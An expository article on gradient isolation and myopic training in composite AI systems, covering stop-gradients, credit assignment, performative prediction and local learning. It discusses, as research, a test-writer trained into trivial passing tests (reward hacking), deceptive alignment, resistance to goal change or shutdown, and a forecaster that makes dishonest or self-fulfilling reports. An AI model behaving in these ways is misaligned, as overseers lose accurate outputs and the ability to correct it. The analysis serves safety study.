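# Gradient isolation between AI components: designs, capability cost and leaks

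## Composite AI systems, credit assignment and short-sighted components

Gradient isolation is a way of training an AI system with several components so that no component receives updates from the loss or reward of a later one. The components may be separate models run in sequence or blocks inside one network. The interface between two components is the point where the upstream component's output becomes the downstream component's input. Engineers often train such systems on the quality of the final result. Gradient isolation gives up some of this training signal in the hope that each upstream component will perform its own task without interfering with the later ones.

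Systems with many components are now ordinary products. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines a compound AI system as one that uses multiple interacting components to perform a task. According to Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the Chinese company Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.6 can run up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 coordinated steps. Moonshot has published how it trained the coordination in the previous version. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel, but neither company has disclosed whether it trains the coordination. Of the 84 works Zhang collected, ten give the whole team one shared reward and only four reward agents individually.

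### A test-writer and a code-writer

The difficulty appears even with two components. Suppose a company wants to turn plain-language requests into working programs. One model, the test-writer, reads the request and writes test cases, each an input paired with the correct output. A second model, the code-writer, uses the request and the tests to write a program. The company counts the job as done when the program passes the tests.

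Suppose the request is for a function that returns the median of a list, the middle value once the numbers are in order. A test that gives the list 9, 1, 4 and expects 4 is useful because it catches a program that just returns the first number. A test that gives a list holding only the number 5 and expects 5 is also correct, but it is useless because the same faulty program passes it.

Now suppose the company trains the test-writer on whether the code passes. Code passes easy tests more often, so training leads the test-writer to write more of them. The pass rate rises without the programs getting any better, and the company can't see this in its numbers because it uses the same tests to judge the programs.

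Researchers have run into this with real models. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) calls it permissiveness collapse. If a model earns reward for tests that programs pass, the test with the highest reward is one that every program passes. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes "self-collusion", where a single model writes both the code and the tests, can see the code while it writes the tests, and settles on trivial ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced the same failure in *MONA* to test a remedy.

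One option is to change what the test-writer is rewarded for. Wang and colleagues use two separate models. They check the test model's tests against a known correct solution, then reward the model when the code fails them. Nunez and Najafirad run every test on sixteen candidate programs and reward each test by how much its pattern of passes and failures reveals about which programs are better, as measured by trusted tests. A test that all sixteen pass earns no reward because it doesn't help distinguish them.

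Both repairs are sensible, but the test-writer's reward still depends on what the code-writer does, so training still selects tests for their downstream effect. The designers have only chosen a better effect, which works when they know which effect to guard against. Farquhar and colleagues object that somebody has to notice bad behaviour before correcting the reward, and that people may not be able to notice it in systems more capable than themselves. Gradient isolation is meant for that case, because it removes the dependence without requiring anyone to predict what the upstream component might do with it.

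### How training assigns credit

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. When there is a right answer to compare the result with, engineers define a loss, a number that grows with the error. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its gradient, which lowers the loss a little each time. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss to the earliest weights. It can cross from one component into another as long as every calculation between them is smooth.

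Gradients can't pass through text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Engineers instead train components that output text or actions with a policy gradient, a rule that raises the probability of each sampled output in proportion to the reward (a score where higher is better) that followed it.

A small calculation with invented figures shows what this does to the test-writer. Let it produce an easy set of tests with probability p and a demanding set with probability 1 − p, where a single weight θ fixes p through the S-shaped function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Suppose the code-writer passes 90% of easy sets and 30% of demanding ones. The expected reward is then

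J = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p,

and its slope with respect to the weight is

dJ/dθ = 0.6 p(1 − p).

That is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so each update makes easy tests more likely on average, until the test-writer produces almost nothing else. This can happen without the test-writer having foresight or any concept of a code-writer.

A local objective, meaning a score computed without the downstream results, could instead give one point whenever all the tests are correct. Easy and demanding sets would then earn the same score, so the slope would be zero. This would remove the push towards easy tests without adding one towards demanding tests, so p would stay where it started, apart from random drift.

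Credit assignment is the part of training that determines which earlier computations to reinforce for a given result. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Abram Demski, 2019) describes it as turning feedback into improvements to a strategy made of interacting pieces. The problem predates modern neural networks and appeared in the classifier systems that the computer scientist John Holland began studying in the 1970s. In those systems, small procedures passed reward back to whichever procedures had activated them, and some accumulated reward by activating useful procedures while contributing nothing themselves.

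Policy gradients can use a much cruder rule that credits a reward to every action that came before it. Demski compares this to a firm that pays its chief executive a share of each quarter's profit without knowing whether the chief executive earned it. Over enough similar quarters, the mistakes average out. The tests come before the code, so this rule also credits the tests with the reward for passing code.

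A final result can shape an upstream component in three ways, and blocking one leaves the others open. If the interface carries numbers, backpropagation can carry a gradient from the downstream loss back to the upstream component. If it carries text or actions, engineers can train the upstream component by assigning the final reward to its sampled output. Without either method, they can still train several versions of the component, try each in the full system and keep the one that does best.

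Many designers deliberately let downstream results influence a component's training. *Optimas* (2025) learns a separate reward for each component and keeps fitting it so that a higher-scoring output also means a better expected result for the whole system. It estimates that result by running the downstream components on the candidate output, so the rewards depend on downstream results even though they are called "local". This is a good idea if the final score can be trusted, but in the median example it would teach the test-writer to write easy tests.

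### The hope behind short-sightedness

A myopic component chooses its outputs for their local score, not for their effects further downstream. This is attractive because training that doesn't score a component on later results gives it less reason to steer them.

The same reasoning applies to correction and replacement. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that an agent pursuing a goal has reason to resist having that goal changed, because the goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it. Shutdown is the extreme case. A test-writer whose training rewarded high pass rates far into the future could in principle do better by preventing a stricter test-writer from replacing it. It would gain nothing by doing this if its training had scored only the tests it was currently writing.

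Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, applied this to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid modification and pursues other aims afterwards. Such a model cooperates now for the sake of a later gain, and a myopic model has no such incentive. Hubinger added that myopia alone would not make a system acceptable. Demski was more doubtful, replying that a system that looks one second ahead would use up the world's resources within half a second if that helped it in the next half. Mark Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, listed several ways in which a model with no regard for future reward might still deceive its trainers. The safety case for myopic components therefore remains unproven, and experiments are needed to find out how far it holds.

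### Demski's three descriptions

Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) gave a general account of learners that optimise along some paths of influence and ignore others. Demski had noticed three terms for what looked like one phenomenon: Hubinger said "myopia", the researcher Scott Garrabrant said "stop-gradients", and Demski had privately been calling it "directionality".

The stop-gradient description comes from game theory. A player's strategy often affects the payoff in two ways. It determines the player's moves, and the other players know it and adapt to it. The payoff can be written as U(x, y), where x is the strategy as played and y is the strategy the others expect. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of a game, a player's strategy x* maximises U(x, x*) over x. The player treats the expected strategy as fixed, even though it is the same as the one played. The stop-gradient operation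 in neural networks has a similar effect, because it lets a value through and blocks the gradient.

Myopia is the same idea applied over time. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Over many rounds, a driver can do better by going straight more often than would be best in a single round, because opponents learn to swerve. Training that rewards only the current round's result will not favour that strategy.

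Directionality concerns beliefs. A forecaster should adjust its forecasts to fit the world without trying to change the world. Ordinary training tends to favor this. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse in order to make the next one far easier. The gradient on the second question strengthens whatever produced the good answer there, but it doesn't specifically strengthen whatever made the question easy, which training has already penalized for the worse first answer. Patterns that only exploit the easy question avoid that penalty and gain more from training, so the manipulation tends to disappear. Demski allows that it could survive by luck, if the same weights both made the second question easier and produced the good answer to it.

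All three descriptions fit the test-writer. Its tests affect the company's final number through their own marks and through the code-writer's response, and a myopic test-writer optimises only the effect through the marks. But the three descriptions are not quite equivalent. Demski's follow-up post, *Defining Myopia* (2019), gives the counterexample of a forecast that comes true because somebody announced it. A forecaster that is scored only on its next forecast, and never looks past that score, can still steer the world by choosing whichever self-fulfilling forecast is easiest to get right.

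### Why independent episodes are not enough

Engineers commonly divide training into episodes, such as one game or one programming job, and assume that nothing in one episode affects another. Demski's first post called this myopia, but *Defining Myopia* retracts that description.

Let w(n, i) be the weight decision n should give reward i. Under what Demski calls absolute myopia, w(n, i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. Under episodic myopia, it is 1 whenever n and i fall in the same episode. Each job in the running example is one episode with two decisions, first the tests and then the code. Gradient isolation requires w(1, 2) = 0, but the company can keep its jobs perfectly independent and still have w(1, 2) = 1. The test-writer then gets credit for the code, which leads it to write easy tests.

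Myopia can also exist without independent episodes. A system that predicts a sequence item by item may use everything it has seen so far, yet optimize each prediction only for its own accuracy, ignoring any effect on later items.

Training on independent episodes can even hide whether an agent is short-sighted. Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives 1 point of reward in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A reward-maximiser that considers only the current episode should press it, and one that looks further ahead should not. Without the button, no episode affects another and the two agents have no reason to behave differently, so the training data cannot show which one the engineers have trained.

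### Three claims about an isolated component

Suppose the company now isolates its test-writer. It could mean any of three things by saying so, and each needs evidence of its own.

The first claim is that the training signal is isolated, meaning that no update to the test-writer uses the code-writer's loss or reward. Engineers can check this by going through the training code and the source of every score.

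The second claim is that the objective gives no incentive to steer what happens downstream, meaning that tests chosen for their effect on the code-writer score no better than they otherwise would. This can be false even when the first claim is true. For example, a reviewer might mark the tests before any code exists by guessing how smoothly the job will go. If the reviewer has learned that jobs go more smoothly with easy tests, easy tests will earn higher marks even though no downstream result enters the marking. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a programmer scores each new feature by estimating how many users it will attract, and the model learns to choose features by forecasting this itself.

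The third claim is that the learned model does not in fact steer. A sound objective cannot establish this, because training shapes behaviour without settling what produces it. Joe Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that reinforcement learning in general makes rewarded actions more likely but leaves open which goals, if any, the model acquires. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a well-known agent that learned to run right rather than seek the coin it was rewarded for collecting, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training.

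A test-writer may already tend to write easy tests because of earlier training, and an objective that neither rewards nor penalizes easy tests will not remove that tendency. Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition and argue that the training is not enough to produce the cognition. Farquhar and colleagues also say that their method removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the model will behave.

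In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define three terms that help separate the last two claims. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and pursued if the learner does it. Easy tests raise the company's pass rate whether or not anyone isolates the test-writer, so the incentive is still present when performance is measured by pass rate. Isolation is an attempt to hide that incentive from the test-writer. In the paper's experiments, simple short-sighted learners almost never found the hidden incentive, but many did once a second process began selecting among them, even though the measure of performance had not changed.

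## Stopping the gradient at the interface between components

When numbers cross the interface, isolating the upstream component takes one line of code. The stop-gradient operator, sg for short, passes its input forward unchanged and has a derivative of zero when backpropagation works backwards:

sg(u) = u, but d sg(u)/du = 0.

The documentation of JAX, a programming library for machine learning, illustrates this with x² at x = 3. The ordinary derivative is 6. With the operator applied to x, the square is still 9 but the derivative is 0. In PyTorch, another library, the same operation is called "detach". *FineART* (2026), a paper on robot control, points out that the operator changes which parameters receive a gradient but doesn't change the model's computation. A given set of weights therefore produces the same output with or without the operator, and only the next update differs.

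### One update worked through

In this example, two components have one weight each. The upstream component multiplies its input x by θ, giving u = θx. The downstream component multiplies u by φ, giving y = φu. The upstream component has a local loss of (u − 1)², and the whole system has a final loss of (y − 9)². Initially, x = 1, θ = 2 and φ = 3, so u = 2 and y = 6.

The gradients are:

- local loss on θ: 2(u − 1)x = 2 × 1 × 1 = +2
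- final loss on θ: 2(y − 9)φx = 2 × (−3) × 3 × 1 = −18
- final loss on φ: 2(y − 9)u = 2 × (−3) × 2 = −12

Training moves each weight against its gradient. Under joint training, θ has a total gradient of −16, so it rises. Replacing y = φu with y = φ·sg(u) removes the −18 and leaves only the +2, so θ falls. The gradient on φ is −12 either way, because the downstream component still receives u and learns from the final loss. With a step size of 0.01, joint training moves θ to 2.16 and isolated training moves it to 1.98, while φ moves to 3.12 in both.

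How much this matters by the end of training depends on whether the downstream component can adapt. If both weights keep training, the isolated system approaches θ = 1 and φ = 9, where both losses are zero, and joint training can reach the same point. If φ stays at 3, joint training settles at θ = 2.8, with a local loss of 3.24 and a final loss of 0.36. Isolated training settles at θ = 1, with a local loss of zero and a final loss of 36. Joint training makes the upstream output almost three times the value that minimizes its local loss, to compensate for the fixed downstream weight. Isolation prevents this compensation, which is why its final loss is so much higher here.

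Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, give a precise rule for what the operator does. Write the loss with two copies of the weights, one for the places outside the operator and one for the places inside it. Differentiate with respect to the outside copy only, then set the two copies equal. For the example this means differentiating

(θ₁x − 1)² + (φθ₂x − 9)²

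with respect to θ₁ and φ, but not θ₂.

With the gradient stopped, the updates may not be the gradient of any loss. If they were, the gradient on θ would change with φ at the same rate as the gradient on φ changes with θ. In the example, the first rate is 0 and the second is 4φθ − 18, which is 6 at the starting weights. Shen and colleagues warn that updates of this kind could cycle indefinitely. *Smooth markets* (2020) makes the more general point that stop-gradients can turn any smooth pattern of updates into the "gradient" of some expression.

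A one-way pipeline, at least in this simple form, avoids the looping problem because the update to θ doesn't depend on φ. So θ can settle by itself, and φ then has a fixed input to adapt to. Two components that feed each other can still loop.

### The upstream component needs its own signal

Engineers mostly use stop-gradients for stability, not to prevent downstream manipulation. DeepSeek's language model *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) has a small indexer that selects which 2,048 earlier tokens (pieces of text) the model uses for each new one. The indexer takes the main model's internal activations as input and has its own loss, which measures how well its scores match the attention weight the main model gives each earlier token. DeepSeek detaches the indexer's input, so the main model learns only from predicting text and the indexer learns only from its own loss.

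*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in a similar design without the detach, the indexer's loss became an extra objective for the main model. When the engineers gave that loss more weight, occasional spikes in its gradient reached the main model, and training diverged within a few hundred steps. With the detach, training was stable at the same settings.

The main limitation of a stop-gradient is that it removes a training signal without supplying another, as a robot controller shows. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) start from a backbone already trained on images and text. They attach an "action expert", a smaller network with random initial weights that produces the robot's movements. In an earlier design without a stop-gradient, the expert's gradients degraded the backbone, and a robot told to put a spoon in a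 bin picked up a piece of trash instead.

The two networks connect only in the attention layers, where the expert reads vectors called keys and values from the backbone. Driess and colleagues put a stop-gradient on both. They say this makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly, since otherwise nothing would train it to represent the information the expert uses. They therefore train the backbone to output tokens that encode a coarse version of the same actions.

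The combination made the robot follow instructions better. But the system could also follow instructions well without the stop-gradient if its training included general image and text data, so the stop-gradient doesn't account for all of the improvement.

### Text already blocks the gradient

In the running example, the interface carries text, which gradients can't cross, so putting sg around the tests would have no effect. An engineer could truthfully say that no gradient flows from the code-writer to the test-writer, even though the whole outcome reward still trains the test-writer.

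Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built systems of both kinds, in which agents had to exchange messages to solve a shared task. In one method, DIAL, the messages were real numbers during training, and the error passed backwards from a message's recipient to its sender. This is pathwise credit, in which the derivative travels back along the message's path and contains a separate correction for each element of the message.

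In the other method, RIAL, the messages were discrete and no gradients passed between agents. The senders still learned which messages were useful, because all the agents shared one reward. They got less information from the reward than they would have from a gradient, since it only showed how well the chosen message had worked. RIAL learned by estimating the value of each possible message, while language-model pipelines generally use policy gradients, but in both cases the outcome reaches the sender through a reward.

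Let π₁ be the test-writer's probability distribution over outputs, R₁ a local score for the tests, and R₂ the reward for passing code. The two possible updates are

outcome-trained: E[(R₁ + R₂) ∇log π₁]

isolated: E[R₁ ∇log π₁].

Here E is the average over sampled jobs, and ∇log π₁ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the sampled output more likely. Both updates differentiate log π₁ and differ only in the number that multiplies the resulting gradient, so isolation has to be applied to that number.

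The earlier pass rates, 90% for easy sets and 30% for demanding ones, show how much this can change. Let p again be the probability of easy tests, and let R₁ be the share of a fixed collection of faulty programs that the tests catch, say 0.5 for easy sets and 0.8 for demanding ones. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the test-writer's weight is then

isolated: (0.5 − 0.8) p(1 − p) = −0.3 p(1 − p)

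outcome-trained: (1.4 − 1.1) p(1 − p) = +0.3 p(1 − p).

Isolated training makes easy tests less likely and outcome training makes them more likely. This is the same reversal as with θ, but no stop-gradient could have produced it.

### Taking the downstream reward out

The obvious place to remove R₂ is the return, the sum of rewards that training credits to an output. To do this, the designer has to end the test-writer's sum at the interface, which may leave no rewards in it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a pipeline in which several language models pass text forward in a fixed order and the reward depends on the last model's answer. Without that reward, the earlier models would have no training signal, so a designer who wanted to isolate them would first have to write local scores for them.

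R₂ can also come back through a learned value estimate. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward still to come. They then credit an output with

R₁ + V(after) − V(before),

where V is the critic's prediction. If the critic learned from the full return, V(after) will be about 0.9 when the tests are easy and 0.3 when they are demanding. The whole push towards easy tests is back, even though R₂ appears nowhere in the test-writer's reward. V(before) does no such harm, because it depends only on the request and shifts the credit for every possible output by the same amount, which cancels on average. The simplest fix is to train the test-writer's critic on R₁ alone.

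Group-normalized rewards need the same treatment. These are now common in training language models, and Zhang lists several multi-agent methods that broadcast one team reward to every agent. In *s³* (2026), eight independent teams attempt each problem. Every token that any member of team g generates then receives the same credit,

A_g = (R_g − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where R_g is the team's reward, the mean and standard deviation are over the eight teams, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a similar baseline, in which one final reward goes to all the agents whose outputs contributed.

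*s³* leaves the messages an agent receives out of that agent's loss, so each agent trains only on the tokens it wrote. This mask doesn't isolate the agents from each other, because the agent that sent a message is still trained on it using the team's reward.

Suppose four teams attempt the median function, again with invented figures. Two write easy tests, which their code passes, and the other two write demanding tests, which their code fails.

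| Team | R₁ | R₂ | Credit from R₁ + R₂ | Credit from R₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, easy tests | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2, easy tests | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3, demanding tests | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 4, demanding tests | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Every credit changes sign. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of the difference in reward, because the credits would still be +1 and −1 if the easy tests had scored only slightly higher. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the mean without dividing, which would give credits of ±0.35 from the combined reward and ±0.15 from R₁ alone. In either version, the designer has to compute the group statistics from R₁ alone, since a team average or standard deviation brings R₂ back into the update.

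Outputs from the downstream component are harder to compare fairly. *Stronger-MAS* (2025), which trains a coder and a tester together, notes that a group comparison is fair only if every output in the group answers the same prompt. The tester's attempts all start from the same request, but the coder's prompt also includes the tests, which differ from one attempt to the next. *Stronger-MAS* therefore branches at each turn and samples several candidates from the same prompt.

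All of this assumes that the components have separate weights. If one model writes both the code and the tests, the code-writing updates properly include R₂, and they also change the test-writer.

### What a stop-gradient learner optimizes instead

Some components can't do without downstream results, because predicting those results is their job. Suppose the company adds a forecaster that reports a probability p that each job's code will pass. The company gives more computing time to the jobs with higher forecasts, so the forecast affects the outcome. Let the real probability of passing be

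f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p,

and suppose the forecaster knows this, so that f(p) is also its belief once it has reported p. Its loss is the squared error (o − p)², where o is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. There are now two ways to lower the loss: report a number closer to the true odds, or change the odds.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. It defines two notions of a best model, which in this example become two notions of a best forecast. L(p, q) denotes the expected loss of reporting p when the real probability is q.

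- A report p is performatively optimal if it minimizes L(p, f(p)). This counts the effect of the report on the outcome.
- A report p* is performatively stable if p = p* minimizes L(p, f(p*)). This holds the outcome probability fixed at whatever p* produces, and asks whether any other report would have done better.

The second definition includes a stop-gradient. In January 2023, Treutlein and Hudson worked out what this implies for AI systems that make forecasts, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Squared error is a strictly proper score, so when the odds are fixed, the true odds are the single best report. A stable report must therefore be a fixed point, p = f(p), which means the forecast is accurate after it has had its effect.

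For the forecaster, the fixed point is p = 0.2 + 0.5p, so p = 0.4. The expected loss splits into the unpredictability of the outcome and the inaccuracy of the report:

L(p, q) = q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

At 0.4 the report is accurate, and the loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A forecaster that optimizes everything faces a different function. Substituting q = f(p) gives

L(p, f(p)) = 0.2 + 0.1p,

which is lowest at p = 0, where the loss is 0.20. This forecaster reports that the code has no chance of passing, although its own belief is then 0.2. The false report costs 0.04 in inaccuracy, but it reduces the unpredictability from 0.24 to 0.16, because a job with a 20% chance is easier to call than one with a 40% chance. The company gets a dishonest forecast and half as many working programs.

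The gradient shows what the operator removes. The full derivative of the loss has two parts:

- through the report: 2(p − f(p)) = p − 0.4
- through the outcome: 0.5 × (1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p

The two parts of the gradient add up to 0.1 for every p, so full optimization always pushes the report down. The stop-gradient deletes the second part. The first part is negative below 0.4 and positive above it, so with small steps the forecaster moves to 0.4 from any starting point.

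In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found that choosing a better score only partly fixes this. For forecasts with two outcomes, they can design scores whose best report is as close to accurate as desired, but these scores make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee such accuracy.

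They also show that the problem is common. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution (in straight-line distance). Quite large errors therefore appear even in simple settings, though these were random toy worlds, and errors in real forecasts could be larger or smaller.

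### Inside or outside the expectation

The forecaster can end up at 0.4 without anyone writing a stop-gradient. It depends on where the gradient sits relative to the average over outcomes:

inside: E[∇(o − p)²], with o drawn using probability f(p)

outside: ∇E[(o − p)²], with o drawn using probability f(p).

Ordinary supervised training uses the inside version. The engineers run the job, record whether the code passed, and differentiate the squared error, treating the recorded result o as a constant. This o is either 0 or 1, and the calculation leaves out any effect the forecast may have had on it. Averaged over many jobs, the gradient is 2(p − f(p)), the same as with the operator, and training leads to p = 0.4.

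The outside version averages before differentiating. The average already includes how the odds change with the forecast, so its derivative contains both parts of the gradient, which leads to 0.

A policy gradient estimates the outside version. Suppose the forecaster is a language model that writes its forecast as text and, for simplicity, can write only 0 or 0.4. Its reward is minus the squared error. Over many jobs, its average reward is -0.20 when it writes 0 and -0.24 when it writes 0.4, so training makes 0 more common. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the same thing happens if a network learns to predict the score of each possible report and the system picks the report with the highest predicted score.

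With the same loss and the same kind of task, the training algorithm can determine whether the forecaster is honest or halves the pass rate. Masking R₂ doesn't help, because the outcome is part of the forecaster's own score. Engineers who must use policy gradients need another way to hold the outcome fixed, such as decoupled approval, which samples the action that receives feedback separately from the action taken. Even the inside version, which holds the outcome fixed, is safe only within a single training run, because searching over training settings and keeping the best-scoring forecaster would again favour the full optimum.

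### Which fixed point?

Training doesn't always reach a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues study repeated retraining, where each new model is the best one for the data the previous model produced. For the forecaster, this means replacing p with f(p) each time. Starting from 0.8, its reports move to 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and so on towards 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and the world doesn't react too sharply to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge.

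Traffic forecasts are a natural example of a sharp reaction, because drivers avoid roads they expect to be congested. With f(p) = 1 − p, retraining from 0.3 gives 0.7, then 0.3, and keeps alternating. Small gradient steps would reach the fixed point at 0.5, but full retraining never does.

A stable model can also perform much worse than the optimum. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) states that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal solutions lie close together under certain assumptions about the loss and the world's response, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that without those assumptions stable solutions can be far from optimal. Whether this is bad depends on what the loss measures, and in the company's case it should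 prefer the forecaster that scores worse on the loss.

A more serious problem for safety is that there may be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast is high enough, and the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three are accurate forecasts, but the bank probably survives at 0.1 and probably fails at 0.9. Between 0.1 and 0.6, f(p) is below p, so a stop-gradient learner moves down to 0.1. Between 0.6 and 0.9, f(p) is above p, so the learner moves up to 0.9. A forecaster that starts at 0.55 therefore ends with a bank that probably survives, and one that starts at 0.65 ends with a probable run, with nothing in the training to favor the first result.

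Full optimization is worse in this example. With squared error, forecasting a run with certainty gives the lowest expected loss. That forecast makes a run 94.6% likely, so its expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 at either of the two outer fixed points. The full optimizer causes a bank run because doing so lowers its expected loss, whereas the stop-gradient learner may cause one only because of where it started.

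Treutlein and Hudson prefer stop-gradients for systems that influence what they predict, roughly because the reports are accurate and the system doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. They don't think this is enough to make such a system safe, because the search for a fixed point can itself have bad effects, and a trained model may pursue some other objective on new questions. Their analysis suggests using these systems where the only fixed point is acceptable, or where a randomly chosen one probably would be.

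They think it's safest to ask only about things the forecast can't influence. The company could do this by allotting the computing time before looking at the forecast. The probability of passing would then not depend on the forecaster's report, so the stable and optimal reports would be the same.

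## Training modules on local objectives and then freezing them

A stop-gradient removes an upstream component's training signal, so the designer has to supply another one. Researchers studying local learning have tried many replacements. They usually split a deep network into modules of consecutive layers and give each module a local objective. Most of this work aims to save memory and time, because ordinary backpropagation makes early layers store their intermediate results until the gradient comes back from the last layer. Splitting the network this way also isolates the modules from each other, so the results show what isolated components can learn.

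The simplest procedure trains one module at a time:

1. Train the first module on its local objective.
2. Freeze it, so that its weights stop changing, and run the training data through it.
3. Train the second module on those outputs with its own local objective, then freeze it too.
4. Continue to the last module, which trains on the real task.

Duan and Príncipe (2021), in *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*, write the two-module version as two minimizations:

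θ₁* minimizes L₁(θ₁), and then θ₂* minimizes L(θ₁*, θ₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two modules, L₁ is the local loss and L is the loss of the whole network. L₁ must not depend on θ₂. In the earlier two-weight example, this procedure trains θ to 1, freezes it, and then trains φ to 9.

Computing L₁ often requires an auxiliary head, a small extra network that converts the module's output into a form the loss function can take as input. Engineers discard this head after training.

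### Three training schedules

Modules can train simultaneously or separately instead of in sequence. In simultaneous training, each batch of data passes through the whole network, and every module updates from its own loss with a stop-gradient on its input. In fully separate training, no module needs another module's output, so the modules can train in any order on different machines.

Duan and Príncipe classify these methods by whether training requires a forward or backward pass through the whole network. Modular training requires neither, while weakly modular training requires only the forward pass. Training modules in sequence on stored outputs is modular, and so is training them fully separately. Training them simultaneously is weakly modular, unless each module reads its inputs from a buffer of the previous module's past outputs.

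All three schedules block the gradient, but they differ in how easily a mistake could let it through. In simultaneous training, the downstream losses are in the same program, so one missing stop-gradient would let their gradients reach an earlier module. In sequential training, the first module finishes training before the second starts, so there is no downstream loss yet that could affect it.

### Greedy InfoMax

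In *Putting An End to End-to-End*, Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) introduced Greedy InfoMax, an influential early design that trains modules without labels. It relies on neighbouring pieces of an image or a recording having a lot in common. For example, a few milliseconds of speech usually come from the same speaker as the next few, and often belong to the same sound. Each module turns every piece into a vector and is trained to pick out the vector of a nearby piece from a set that also contains randomly chosen ones.

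Let z_t be the vector for piece t, and z_{t+k} the vector for the piece k steps later. Each candidate z_j gets the score

f(z_j, z_t) = exp(z_jᵀ W_k z_t),

where W_k is a learned matrix. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

−log [ f(z_{t+k}, z_t) / Σ_j f(z_j, z_t) ],

with the sum taken over the true neighbour and the random candidates. If there are four candidates with equal scores, the module is guessing and the loss is log 4, about 1.39. If the true neighbour scores e² and the others score 1, the true neighbour has 71% of the total and the loss is 0.34. Lowering the loss pushes the module to keep whatever neighbouring pieces share, such as the object in the picture or the identity of the speaker. A stop-gradient on each module's input blocks any signal from the modules above.

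Löwe and colleagues trained networks this way, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to the final vectors. They compared the results with those of networks trained end-to-end on a very similar objective and networks trained directly on labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | InfoNCE, end-to-end | InfoNCE, isolated | Labels, end-to-end | Labels, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
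| Objects in images | 80.5 | 81.9 | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| Speaker identity | 99.6 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Speech sounds | 64.9 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 73.4 |

When trained with InfoNCE, the isolated modules did about as well as the jointly trained ones. Their lead on images is too small to be meaningful, since the end-to-end score had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over four runs. When every module was instead trained on the final task with labels, the same stop-gradients lowered scores by six points on images and four on speech sounds.

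### How a module can score well and still harm the network

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, measured the accuracy lost by training modules locally. They split a 32-layer image classifier into modules and trained each to predict the label through its own small classifier. The error rate rose from 7.37% with end-to-end training to 10.30% with two modules, 16.07% with four and 24.59% with sixteen.

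The first modules were better at the task than the same layers of the jointly trained network, but the later modules added little. The researchers estimated that the early isolated modules had discarded information about the label, while the jointly trained network kept it through all its layers.

For example, suppose each input consists of three bits, a, b and c. The right answer is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match, and c agrees with the answer 75% of the time. The first module can pass on only two of the bits, and its head can use only one bit at a time. Neither a nor b predicts the answer alone, so the local loss trains the module to pass on c, which leaves room for only one of a and b. The second module could compare a with b if it received both, but without them it can't do better than 75%. End-to-end training would teach the first module to pass on a and b, and accuracy would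 reach 100%. *Go beyond End-to-End Training* (2023) calls this kind of information loss irreversible, because later modules can't recover information that never reaches them.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose making each module also keep enough information to reconstruct the original image. With sixteen modules, this cut the error from 24.59% to 12.75%. The best weight on the label was low for early modules and higher for later ones.

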